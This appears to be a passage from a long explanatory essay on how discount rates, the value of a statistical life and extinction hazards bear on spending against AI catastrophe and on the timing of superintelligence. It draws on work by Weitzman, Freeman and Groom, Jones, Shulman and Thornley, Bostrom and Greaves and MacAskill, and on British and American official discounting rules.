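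Nesje and colleagues also put the two groups' median values into an updated version of Nordhaus's climate model. The philosophers had a lower ρ (0.075 percent, among the ten who gave both values) but a higher η (1.25 against 1), and the two differences nearly cancelled out. The best carbon price for 2020 was $219 a ton with the philosophers' values and $227 with the economists'. Warming at the end of the century was about 1.4°C in both cases.

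This agreement concerns goods and would not carry over to a decision about extinction. If welfare would otherwise continue at its present level forever, the economists' median ρ of 0.5 percent makes the future worth 200 years of present welfare. A ρ of 0.075 percent makes it worth about 1,300 years, and at zero its value has no limit unless humanity may die out for some other reason. The difference in η cannot offset this gap, because η discounts consumption rather than welfare.

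### Whether a market or a vote could settle the disagreement

Markets let people with different values of ρ follow separate plans. The patient lend to the impatient at an interest rate that reflects everyone's preferences, though the rich have more influence on it. This works for pensions and holidays but not for the climate or human survival, because impatient people cannot accept a higher risk of extinction for themselves while patient people stay safe.

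A majority vote would produce a single rate. If voters differ only in ρ, the median voter's preferred rate wins, so the economists in the survey would settle on 0.5 percent and the philosophers on zero. But the result does not reflect how far the losing voters' preferred rates are from the winning one and, like a market, a vote excludes people not yet born.

The economists Geoffrey Heal and Antony Millner regard ρ as a basic ethical choice with several legitimate answers. In a 2014 paper on climate policy, they proposed combining people's different rates instead of choosing one. Suppose half the population has a ρ of zero, the other half has a ρ of 2 percent, and both halves have equal influence. Averaging their discount factors gives a rate of 1 percent for the coming year, but only 0.24 percent for the year that begins a century from now. By then the impatient half gives welfare so little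 weight that the patient half's view largely determines the result. In the very long run, the combined rate falls to the lowest rate anyone holds.

If the population of 2126 has the same mix of views and averages them again, it will use 1 percent for the year ahead and abandon the more patient plan made a century earlier. In 2015 Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that any efficient way of combining different rates leads to such reversals, unless one person's rate decides everything. Millner and Heal replied that a society can avoid them by tying its rates to calendar dates, so that it still uses 0.24 percent when 2126 arrives. The people of 2126 would then have to follow a compromise between the views of people who died long before.

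## The case for a rate that falls with distance, and the rules governments use

The combined rate that Heal and Millner proposed falls over time because people disagree about how much later welfare matters. Uncertainty can have the same effect even if everyone agrees. Nobody knows what return capital will earn centuries from now. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) concluded from this that governments should discount a project's most distant benefits at the lowest rate that could turn out to be right.

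### Averaging present values

Suppose the right discount rate for all future years is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent, and a government must decide on a project before it can find out which. Weitzman's method is to calculate the present value at each rate and average the two results. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth $370,000 today at 1 percent and $1,150 at 7 percent. The average is about $185,000, which is the same as discounting at a single rate of 1.7 percent. Discounting at 4 percent, the average of the two rates, would give a present value of only $19,800.

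Present value of $1 million, with even odds of a 1 percent and a 7 percent rate:

| Delay | Average present value | Constant rate that gives this value | Rate for the next year alone | Present value at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $707,000 | 3.5% | 3.1% | $676,000 |
| 50 years | $321,000 | 2.3% | 1.3% | $141,000 |
| 100 years | $185,000 | 1.7% | 1.02% | $19,800 |
| 200 years | $68,000 | 1.35% | 1.00% | $390 |
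| 500 years | $3,450 | 1.14% | 1.00% | less than a cent |

After a century, the 7 percent case supplies only 0.3 percent of the average, although both cases are equally likely.

The two columns of rates are easy to confuse. The constant rate covers the whole delay, while the rate for the next year covers a single step, such as year 100 to year 101, and falls much faster. Official schedules list yearly rates. A low rate in a distant year leaves the discounting for earlier years in place. The blog post *328. Weitzman discounting* gives the example of a yearly rate that has dropped to zero by year 100. A benefit in that year would still be discounted for each of the ninety-nine years before it.

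The result also depends on the uncertainty lasting. In Weitzman's example, a single coin toss sets the rate permanently. If a new toss set the rate every year, high and low years would largely offset each other. The effective rate would then stay at 3.9 percent however long the delay, and $1 million a century away would be worth $21,500 today.

Newell and Pizer (2003), in *Discounting the distant future*, fitted two kinds of model to two centuries of US interest rates to estimate how long changes in rates last. In a random walk, changes in the rate don't fade, so it can drift far from where it began. In a mean-reverting model, the rate tends to return to a long-run average. Under the random walk, the annual discount rate fell from 4 percent to 2 percent after 100 years, 1 percent after 200 and 0.5 percent after 300. A benefit of $1 million 400 years away was then worth more than $6,000 today,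 over 40,000 times the 15 cents it would be worth under conventional discounting at a constant 4 percent. The effect is weaker in the mean-reverting model because periods of low rates tend to end.

The difference was much smaller for climate policy. Newell and Pizer found that allowing for uncertain rates almost doubled the expected present value of cutting emissions. The effect was presumably limited because much of that value comes from the next century or so, before high and low rates have had long to diverge. House prices also seem to imply a falling rate.

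The method is very sensitive to the lowest candidate rate. If the analyst in the example gives a 1 percent chance to a rate of zero and splits the rest evenly as before, the value of $1 million in 500 years rises from $3,450 to $13,400, and the value of $1 million in 1,000 years rises from $24 to about $10,000. Two analysts can therefore differ by a factor of 400 at 1,000 years because of a possibility that both consider very unlikely, and two centuries of interest rates give little help in deciding between them.

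Weitzman's argument is also mainly about discounting goods. Only ρ discounts welfare, so uncertainty about growth is no reason to use a falling rate for extinction, though uncertainty about ρ might be. Suppose someone gives even odds to a ρ of 0.1 percent and a ρ of 1 percent. The future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare at the first rate and 100 at the second, for an average of 550, whereas the midpoint rate of 0.55 percent gives only 182. But averaging over moral views is much more controversial than averaging over forecasts.

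### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

In 2004 the French economist Christian Gollier pointed out that an equally natural calculation gives the opposite result. It carries the cost forward to the date of the benefit instead of bringing the benefit back to today. A dollar invested for 200 years grows to $7.32 at 1 percent and to about $753,000 at 7 percent, and the average of the two is about $376,000. A project that pays $1 million in 200 years beats that average only if it costs less than $2.66 today, whereas Weitzman's method would allow a cost of $68,000. Averaging future values implies a rate of 6.6 percent at 200 years, and this rate rises with distance towards the highest candidate, while Weitzman's falls towards the lowest.

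Averaging future values wrongly treats all future dollars as equally useful. If capital earns 7 percent for two centuries, people will probably be vastly richer, and more money will do them little good. Suppose that η is 1 and ρ is zero, so that by the Ramsey formula consumption grows at the rate capital earns. In the 7 percent case, people end up 753,000 times as rich as today. An extra dollar does them 1/753,000 as much good, so the $753,000 that a dollar invested today would become is worth one of today's dollars. In the 1 percent case, the invested dollar would become $7.32, which is also worth one of today's dollars. A dollar spent on the project therefore costs a dollar in both cases. But the project's $1 million is worth $1.33 in today's dollars in the 7 percent case and $137,000 in the 1 percent case. The average is $68,000, which is Weitzman's figure.

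Freeman (2010) proved that, within Weitzman's model, a planner who judges projects by expected future value can reject some that would raise expected welfare, while expected present value measures their value correctly. More uncertainty about interest rates raises an investment's average future value but lowers expected welfare, because the planner prefers to spread consumption evenly over time. Gollier and Weitzman later agreed that the discount rate falls with distance towards the lowest candidate rate.

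The resolution assumes that high returns and high incomes go together. If capital earned 7 percent a year for two centuries but most people got no richer, losing the $753,000 would matter a great deal to them.

### Plans that later governments would cancel

An official schedule of falling discount rates can lead to the same reversals as Heal and Millner's combined rate. Suppose a government discounts at 3.5 percent for the first 30 years and at 2.5 percent for years 76 to 125. In 2026, officials consider a scheme that would cost £1 million in 2106 and return £2.4 million in 2136. Both dates are more than 75 years away, so the scheme has to earn only 2.5 percent a year, which means returning £2.1 million, and they approve it. In 2106, the 3.5 percent rate applies to the same 30 years. The scheme now has to return £2.8 million, so officials cancel it, even though its cost and return have not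 changed.

There is a good reply if the rate falls because of uncertainty. By 2106 people will have learned something about which rate was right. In Weitzman's example, they will know whether it is 1 or 7 percent. They will go ahead if it is 1 percent and cancel if it is 7, as the planners of 2026 would have wanted.

This reply doesn't help a government that restarts the same schedule every year, ignoring anything it has learned over eighty years. It also doesn't help if the schedule falls because people disagree about ρ, since no later evidence will show who was right.

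### Britain's falling schedule

The British Treasury sets its rates in the Green Book, a manual for deciding whether public projects are worth their cost. Until October 2026 the headline rate was 3.5 percent. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), which came out in February, builds that figure from the Ramsey formula and an extra allowance for catastrophic risk, L:

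r = ρ + L + ηg = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1 × 2.0%) = 3.5%

The rate dropped to 3 percent after 30 years and to 2.5 percent after 75, because the values in the formula become more uncertain. Since 2018, HM Treasury has not allowed present value calculations to run beyond 125 years.

For effects on life and health, which are welfare rather than goods, the Treasury left out the wealth term (ηg) and started the discount rate at 1.5 percent. If a project lasted more than 50 years, officials also had to repeat the calculation without pure time preference. The Treasury took this second calculation from the *Stern Review*, so Britain had adopted part of Stern's position, but only as a check on the main result.

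HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) concluded that a review of the discount rate would help officials assess "transformational" projects fairly. The Treasury gave that review to the economists Ben Groom and Mark Freeman, who had written the 2010 proof about Weitzman's model. The table compares the February guidance with the rates Freeman and Groom recommended in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026). The last row applies each schedule to £1 million a century away.

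| Years ahead | Guidance: standard | Guidance: no pure time preference | Guidance: health | Review: standard | Review: social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.00% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.57% | 1.286% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.14% | 1.071% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| 126–200 | none | 1.71% | none | none | none |
| 201–300 | none | 1.29% | none | none | none |
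| 301 and over | none | 0.86% | none | none | none |
| £1 million in 100 years | £50,800 | £77,400 | £276,000 | £77,800 | £339,000 |

Freeman and Groom kept ρ at 0.5 percent, cut expected growth to 1.5 percent and raised η to 1.25. They subtracted half a percentage point for the chance of rare economic disasters, which makes people want to save more, and arrived at 1.875 percent. Inflation-linked British government bonds were yielding between 1.7 and 2.2 percent at the time. The ethical and market approaches therefore gave almost the same risk-free rate, and Freeman and Groom argued that people often overstate the gap between them. They chose a risk-free rate of 2 percent, which is also the median recommendation in the 2014 survey of economists, and added 1 percentage point for risk because the benefits of most projects rise and fall with the economy.

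They studied British consumption from 1830 to 2025 to find out how fast the rate should fall. The existing schedule was based on old models and historical US interest rates. Ordinary fluctuations in growth were too small and brief to lower the long-run rate much. Only the possibility of growth settling at a permanently lower level had a substantial effect, as one would expect from Weitzman's example with the single coin toss. Many of the people they surveyed expected growth to slow from 1.5 to 1 percent over the next century. The resulting rate falls by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years, compared with a full point in the existing schedule.

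Freeman and Groom recommended having no standard rate beyond 125 years, because any error in the rate compounds until it dominates the result. Officials would have to analyse the welfare of later generations directly. They would do the same for transformational projects, some of which could change the growth rate of the whole economy. Freeman and Groom also wanted to replace the extra calculation without pure time preference with a year-by-year account of undiscounted benefits and a separate discussion of fairness between generations. That is more transparent in one way, but it leaves ministers with a single present value in which ρ is 0.5 percent.

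In the Budget of 28 October 2026, the government announced a cut in the headline rate to 3 percent and promised to review the rate every five years, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The university's announcement gives no new rates for the longer horizons.

The Green Book of 2003 was the first edition with falling rates, and Freeman and Groom credit it with persuading many other governments to adopt them. Norway's rates fall more steeply than Britain's. In 2014 the Norwegian finance ministry set a rate of 4 percent for the first 40 years, 3 percent up to year 75 and 2 percent after that. Under this schedule, one million kroner a century from now is worth about 45,000 kroner today.

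### American rates since 2003

American agencies have mostly used constant rates. In 2003 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructed them, in Circular A-4, to calculate the costs and benefits of regulations at both 3 and 7 percent. The 3 percent rate was the real return on long-term government debt. In 2023 OMB replaced both rates with 2 percent. It also tied the new rate to a moving average of ten-year Treasury yields so that it would update automatically, according to the White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024).

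Agencies had to use the new circular for proposed rules from March 2024 and for all other final rules from January 2025. OMB withdrew it a month later and reinstated the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts. President Trump had directed OMB to do so in an executive order on deregulation. EDGI, a group that monitors US environmental data, reports in *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that the Environmental Protection Agency then changed the rate it tells its staff to use and took down a link to the 2023 guidance.

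In late 2026, the discount rates for regulations are again 3 and 7 percent. OMB published new rates in March 2026, but they apply only to decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, and not to regulatory analysis or the cost-benefit analysis of public investment (OMB 2026).

The government went back from a 2 percent discount rate to the old rates of 3 and 7 percent, which reduced the weight of benefits a century away by a factor of 2.7 at 3 percent and 120 at 7 percent.

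### A risk that policy can change

There is no well-known case of a government using its discount schedule to value the prevention of human extinction or an AI catastrophe. Freeman and Groom do not mention AI in their summary. Their closest category is "social insurance", for projects that pay off most when society is in serious trouble, such as pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. They would discount these at 1.5 percent at first, half the standard rate. Protection against an AI disaster that wrecked the economy would seem to qualify. They also advise against standard discounting for irreversible losses such as extinction, and prefer methods that value keeping options open, though they give this advice in a discussion of the natural environment.

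The Green Book's catastrophe allowance, L, covers more than the yearly chance of a catastrophe, so it may be a less obvious place to put AI risk than it looks. The Treasury also included a small premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with incomes. If the full 1 percent were the yearly chance of a catastrophe, it would imply a 63 percent chance within a century, compared with almost 10 percent on Stern's figure. According to Freeman and Groom, the allowance mixed existential risk, the risk that individuals die and the risk that projects become obsolete, in unspecified amounts. They recommended keeping the 1 percent but treating it purely as a premium for project risk.

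A fixed allowance of any size is the same for every option officials compare. This does no harm when they are planning a bridge, which does not affect whether humanity survives. For AI policy, the effect on survival may be the main reason to act. Suppose pure time preference is 0.5 percent, the extinction hazard is 1 percent a year, and welfare otherwise continues at its present level. The future is then worth 67 years of present welfare (1 divided by 0.015). A safety policy that permanently halved the hazard would raise this to 100 years, a gain of 33 years. If officials discount at 1.5 percent both with and without the policy, they will record no gain. A policy that sped up AI and doubled the hazard would reduce the future's value to 40 years of present welfare, but officials would record only the benefits of faster progress.

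A constant allowance for extinction risk also fits AI badly if, as Jones assumes, the danger is concentrated in a short period. A 10 percent risk of extinction in the next 20 years reduces expected welfare in every later year by 10 percent. An allowance of 1 percent a year would instead reduce it by 18 percent in year 20 and 87 percent in year 200.

Officials can avoid both problems by following Cowen and Parfit's advice and moving the risk from the discount rate to the benefits. For each option, they would estimate the probability that humanity survives to each future year and multiply that year's welfare by it. As Freeman and Groom point out, any adjustment to the discount rate has an equivalent adjustment to the expected benefits, so the answer for the bridge would not change. Officials would also have to remove extinction from the allowance to avoid counting the risk twice.

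## The case that the lives of people now alive settle the matter

An official who multiplies each later year's welfare by the chance of reaching it still has to decide how much those years count. Some economists and philosophers think officials can avoid that decision. If AI kills everyone within 5 to 20 years, the victims will include most people now alive, and governments already have a method for valuing small changes in those people's risk of death. If preventing their deaths is enough to justify a large safety programme, officials don't need to agree on how much welfare in 2200 matters.

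### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Researchers estimate this value by asking people what they would pay, or by observing the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

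Jones values the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40, at $10 million. Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, so this equals roughly 180 years of consumption. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, that is 6 to 12 percent of income a year.

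The response to Covid-19 offers a rough check on these large numbers. Americans cut economic activity by nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Jones admits that the comparison is loose, because the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. People also knew that staying at home would protect them, whereas it is much less clear what would make AI safe.

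### How much safety to buy

What people would pay to remove a risk is only an upper limit on what they should spend, since the money may not remove much of it. In Jones's model, a person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of T years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as people spend more. If V is the welfare of the rest of a person's life and β discounts it to today, the person wants to maximise

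u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Another dollar for safety costs u′(c) in lost consumption and adds −δ′(x)βV in expected welfare. At the best level of spending, the two are equal. Multiplying both by x and rearranging gives a condition for s, the share of income that goes to safety:

s / (1 − s) = ε × δ × L

Here ε is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the remaining risk, and L is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. With ε = 0.01, δ = 1 percent and L = 180, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of their income.

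That is a rough lower bound, because ε and δ themselves depend on spending. For the full calculation, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now. He also assumes that no amount of money can remove half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. For the United States, this would cost more than $4 trillion a year.

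| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also care about one later generation | 29.5% |

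Spending is lower than in the baseline both when safety work is ineffective and when it is very effective, because in the second case a smaller sum is enough. The discount rate has a modest effect. Jones discounts the ten years before the danger at 1 percent a year, and a rate of 7 percent would lower baseline spending only to about 9.6 percent of GDP.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including an extinction risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The best spending level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent.

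Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar does too little good. This is roughly the case when ξ × T × w is less than 1, where ξ is the share of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove and w is what people would pay to remove all of it, in years of income. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3 and it would be best to spend nothing.

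The weakest number in the calculation is ξ. Decades of research support a value of life near $10 million, though mostly for risks about a hundred times smaller than 1 percent. Nobody has comparable evidence on how much AI risk a trillion dollars would remove. In the simulations, ξ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.99, an assumption that reflects a lack of evidence about safety research. The average of 8.1 percent is therefore not a sensible budget target. It is much safer to draw the more modest conclusion that people would gain from spending far more than they do now, if useful work is available.

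### A cost-benefit test for particular measures

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a list of measures would pass the test that US agencies apply to road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the coming century, they use Toby Ord's estimates of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Combined and spread evenly over the century, these estimates give a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, an American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

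Shulman and Thornley's measures include better protective equipment, early detection of new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They estimate that the package would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Even if all the costs come at the start, all the benefits come ten years later and the discount rate is 7 percent, the benefits are worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans already alive. With the values they find most plausible (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

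Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. They defend it by saying that the package would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds that resemble ours. The package would still break even at about 0.06 points. Most of the money is for pandemics, however, so the result is only weak evidence about AI spending. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. On their cautious assumptions, that part pays for itself if it has as little as a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The $10 billion is also tiny compared with Jones's figures, since 1 percent of American GDP is about $280 billion every year. Both calculations imply that governments spend too little, but they differ on how much is enough.

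Shulman and Thornley think that longtermists should campaign for this kind of policy too. Voters would reject a government that imposed extreme sacrifices for the sake of people who may never exist, but they could support a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley think such a policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much. It would leave out some measures, such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. These do little for most people now alive, so governments should fund them only as far as present citizens are willing to pay. Shulman and Thornley also count very cautious regulation of technology as a burden on the present generation, because it could delay cures for disease.

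### Why the same premise can favour speed

People now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves a great deal, so they have much to gain from AI as well as much to lose. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for those gains. In the simplest model, AI raises consumption growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of extinction.

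A $10 million life with 40 years left is worth $250,000 a year, about six times yearly consumption, which this paper puts at $40,000. One more year of AI costs 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's, and brings a gain of 10 percent. People should continue until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, when the cost equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on η, the rate at which extra consumption loses value.

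If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent and η is 1 (logarithmic utility), people should keep using AI for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times as rich and the total risk of extinction would be 33 percent. If η is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 percent, and if it is 3, after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should not start, because the risk in the first year is equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption, while the gain is only 10 percent. The discount rate doesn't affect these results, because the extra consumption and the loss of life both last forever and discounting shrinks them in the same proportion.

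In a second model, the risk comes all at once when people adopt AI, and AI may also reduce deaths from other causes. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When η is 2 or 3, welfare has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth adds little to it. But a longer life adds whole years of welfare. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and many people would take a considerable risk for that.

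Lowering the discount rate in this model can either reduce or increase the acceptable risk. Jones lowered the rate of time preference, net of the birth rate, from 1 percent to minus 0.45 percent. With unlimited consumption and an η of 2, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI left mortality unchanged, because the future counted for more. If AI halved mortality, the acceptable risk rose from 30 to 91 percent. The 91 percent figure is a poor guide to the interests of people now alive, because the model also counts people born later, and with a fixed birth rate, fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever.

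The two papers by Jones are compatible, although they appear to conflict. The earlier one is about whether to accept a fixed risk, while the later one assumes that AI is coming and is about how much to spend on making it safer. Someone might reasonably accept a 4 percent risk if nothing could reduce it, but spend a good deal to reduce it if that were possible. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until it is safer, an option the earlier paper leaves out. The earlier paper also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and many people would disagree.

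### When to launch

Binder published a simple model of such a delay in 2021. In it, humanity faces a constant background risk of extinction until it builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The launch may itself cause extinction, but a successful launch ends the background risk. Safety work makes the launch less risky every year, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of success rises by more each year than the background risk. If the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk falls to about 1 percent.

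In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist, so he replaces the background risk of extinction with their ordinary risk of death. They have about 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, 25 times the background risk in the example above. Bostrom assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

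If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people a longer life on average as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 97 percent. A 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, slightly more than the roughly 40 years people would have left without launching. If success would add only 20 years of life, the limit is 33 percent.

The value of these very long lives still depends on a long-run discount rate, a problem this position was supposed to avoid. The lives belong to people now alive, but most of the 1,400 years lie centuries ahead. Discounted at 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 33 years today and one of 40 years is worth 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

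Usually it is also possible to launch later. Let p be the risk of launching today, k the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the present death rate and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. Discounted at ρ, life after success is worth 1/(m₁ + ρ) years, which can be called L. Waiting a year gives people one more year of ordinary life and makes the launch safer, which adds kpL. But some people die while they wait, and the benefits come later for everyone else, which together cost (m₀ + ρ)(1 − p)L. Setting the gains equal to the cost gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

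p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + k)

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, p* is 19 percent without discounting and 15 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent. The 19 percent compares with 1 percent in the example from Binder's model, and nearly all of the difference comes from counting individual deaths instead of extinction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following delays.

| Yearly fall in risk | Discount rate | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
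|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| None | 3% | launch now | launch now | never | never |
| 1% | 0% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 1% | 3% | launch now | launch now | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| 10% | 0% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 10% | 3% | launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
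| 50% | 0% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Discounting matters little when safety work is fast, because the wait is short anyway, but it matters a lot when the risk is high and progress is slow. With a risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, people who don't discount should launch at once, while people who discount at 3 percent should wait 29 years. Those who don't discount accept the greater risk because they put more value on the extra centuries of life.

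The effect can reverse if AI also makes life better. Suppose that each year of life after a successful launch is twice as good as a year now and that the risk falls by 10 percent a year. Raising the discount rate from 0 to 3 percent then raises the acceptable risk from 19 to 25 percent, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. Giving priority to the worst off would favour an even earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom also warns that governments could handle a pause badly. They might drive the work into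 military programmes or less careful countries, or find the pause hard to end.

### Objections to counting only the living

Readers on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper raised many objections, including one to a footnote saying that the risk could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the now-or-never calculation would justify killing 97 percent of humanity to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would accept this, so average life expectancy cannot be all that matters, even if only people now alive count.

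Others pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death. A superintelligence, or the few people who controlled it, might keep everyone else alive in terrible conditions. Bostrom, by contrast, argues that a badly designed superintelligence might leave many people alive, so an even higher chance of building one could be tolerable. His argument holds only if the survivors' lives are worth living, and a permanent loss of human control gives little assurance of that.

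Several readers objected that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, for example, it might be best to launch in 50 years. But the paper gives no probability for such a breakthrough, so its main results may overstate the case for speed.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculations concern people's well-being instead of what they want. He suspects that most people would refuse any sizeable risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life. He thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he criticises the paper for not discussing consent. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but argues that it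 roughly cancels out, since the old want more time for their grandchildren and the young want help sooner for their grandparents. Häggström points out that this covers only relatives who are already alive.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of publishing a striking case for speed while leaving himself room to say that it merely follows from an assumption. Bostrom states in the paper that it does not support any particular policy and that he has left the interests of later generations for future work. In the forum discussion he added that he would not endorse the narrow view all things considered, though it might be one part of a more plausible view. He also conceded that people might well quote the paper carelessly. This is a fair defence of the calculations, but a less convincing one of the comparison with surgery, which he presents as the right way to think about superintelligence without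 adding that it applies only if later generations don't count.

He also argued that governments in practice do far more for their present citizens than for people in the distant future. His critics replied that caring less about later people is very different from not caring whether any exist. Few politicians would be content for humanity to die out as long as everyone now alive had a long and happy life.

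Even a limited concern for later people delays the launch considerably. In Bostrom's model without discounting, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, people who care only about themselves should wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 19 percent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 20 years, when the risk would be about 6 percent.

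## The case for counting the long future in full, less the chance of extinction

Bostrom's calculations leave out everyone born after the launch. Longtermists think those people together matter most, because there may be so many of them. They count a year of good life the same whether someone lives it now or in a million years, and they discount the later year only for the chance that humanity dies out first.

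*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are the ones that do most for the far future, meaning everything beyond the next century or so. Its moral premise is a ρ of zero, as in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley). The rest of the argument is numerical. If humanity lasts a million years with 10 billion lives a century, 100 trillion people are still to come. Greaves and MacAskill consider this figure very cautious. Their main estimate is 10^24, which allows for space settlement and conscious digital minds.

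Greaves and MacAskill compare ways of spending $100. Bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe this century, and they think $1 billion of well-chosen work would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. Each $100 then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion, which is worth 100 lives if 100 trillion people are to come, and a trillion lives on their main estimate of the future population. They admit that no hard evidence supports the AI figures. With 100 trillion future people, their other current examples, asteroid detection and pandemic defence, do slightly or much worse than bednets.

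Even the cautious figure is based on the assumption that humanity survives for a million years on average. Whether that is reasonable depends on the extinction hazard, which is the chance that humanity goes extinct in a given year if it has survived until then.

### From a yearly hazard to an expected future

If the chance of extinction is h every year, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t. When h is small, weighting later welfare by the chance of survival is almost the same as discounting it at a yearly rate of h, as Stern did with a ρ of 0.1 percent.

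The expected length of the future follows in two lines. Call it W, and count the year that is just beginning. Humanity gets this year, and with probability 1 − h it starts the next one in exactly the same position. So

W = 1 + (1 − h)W, which gives W = 1/h

Stern's hazard of 0.1 percent gives an expected future of 1,000 years, and a hazard of 1 percent gives 100. If the hazard is h₁ for the first N years and h₂ from then on, the formula has one part for each period:

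W = [1 − (1 − h₁)^N] / h₁ + (1 − h₁)^N / h₂

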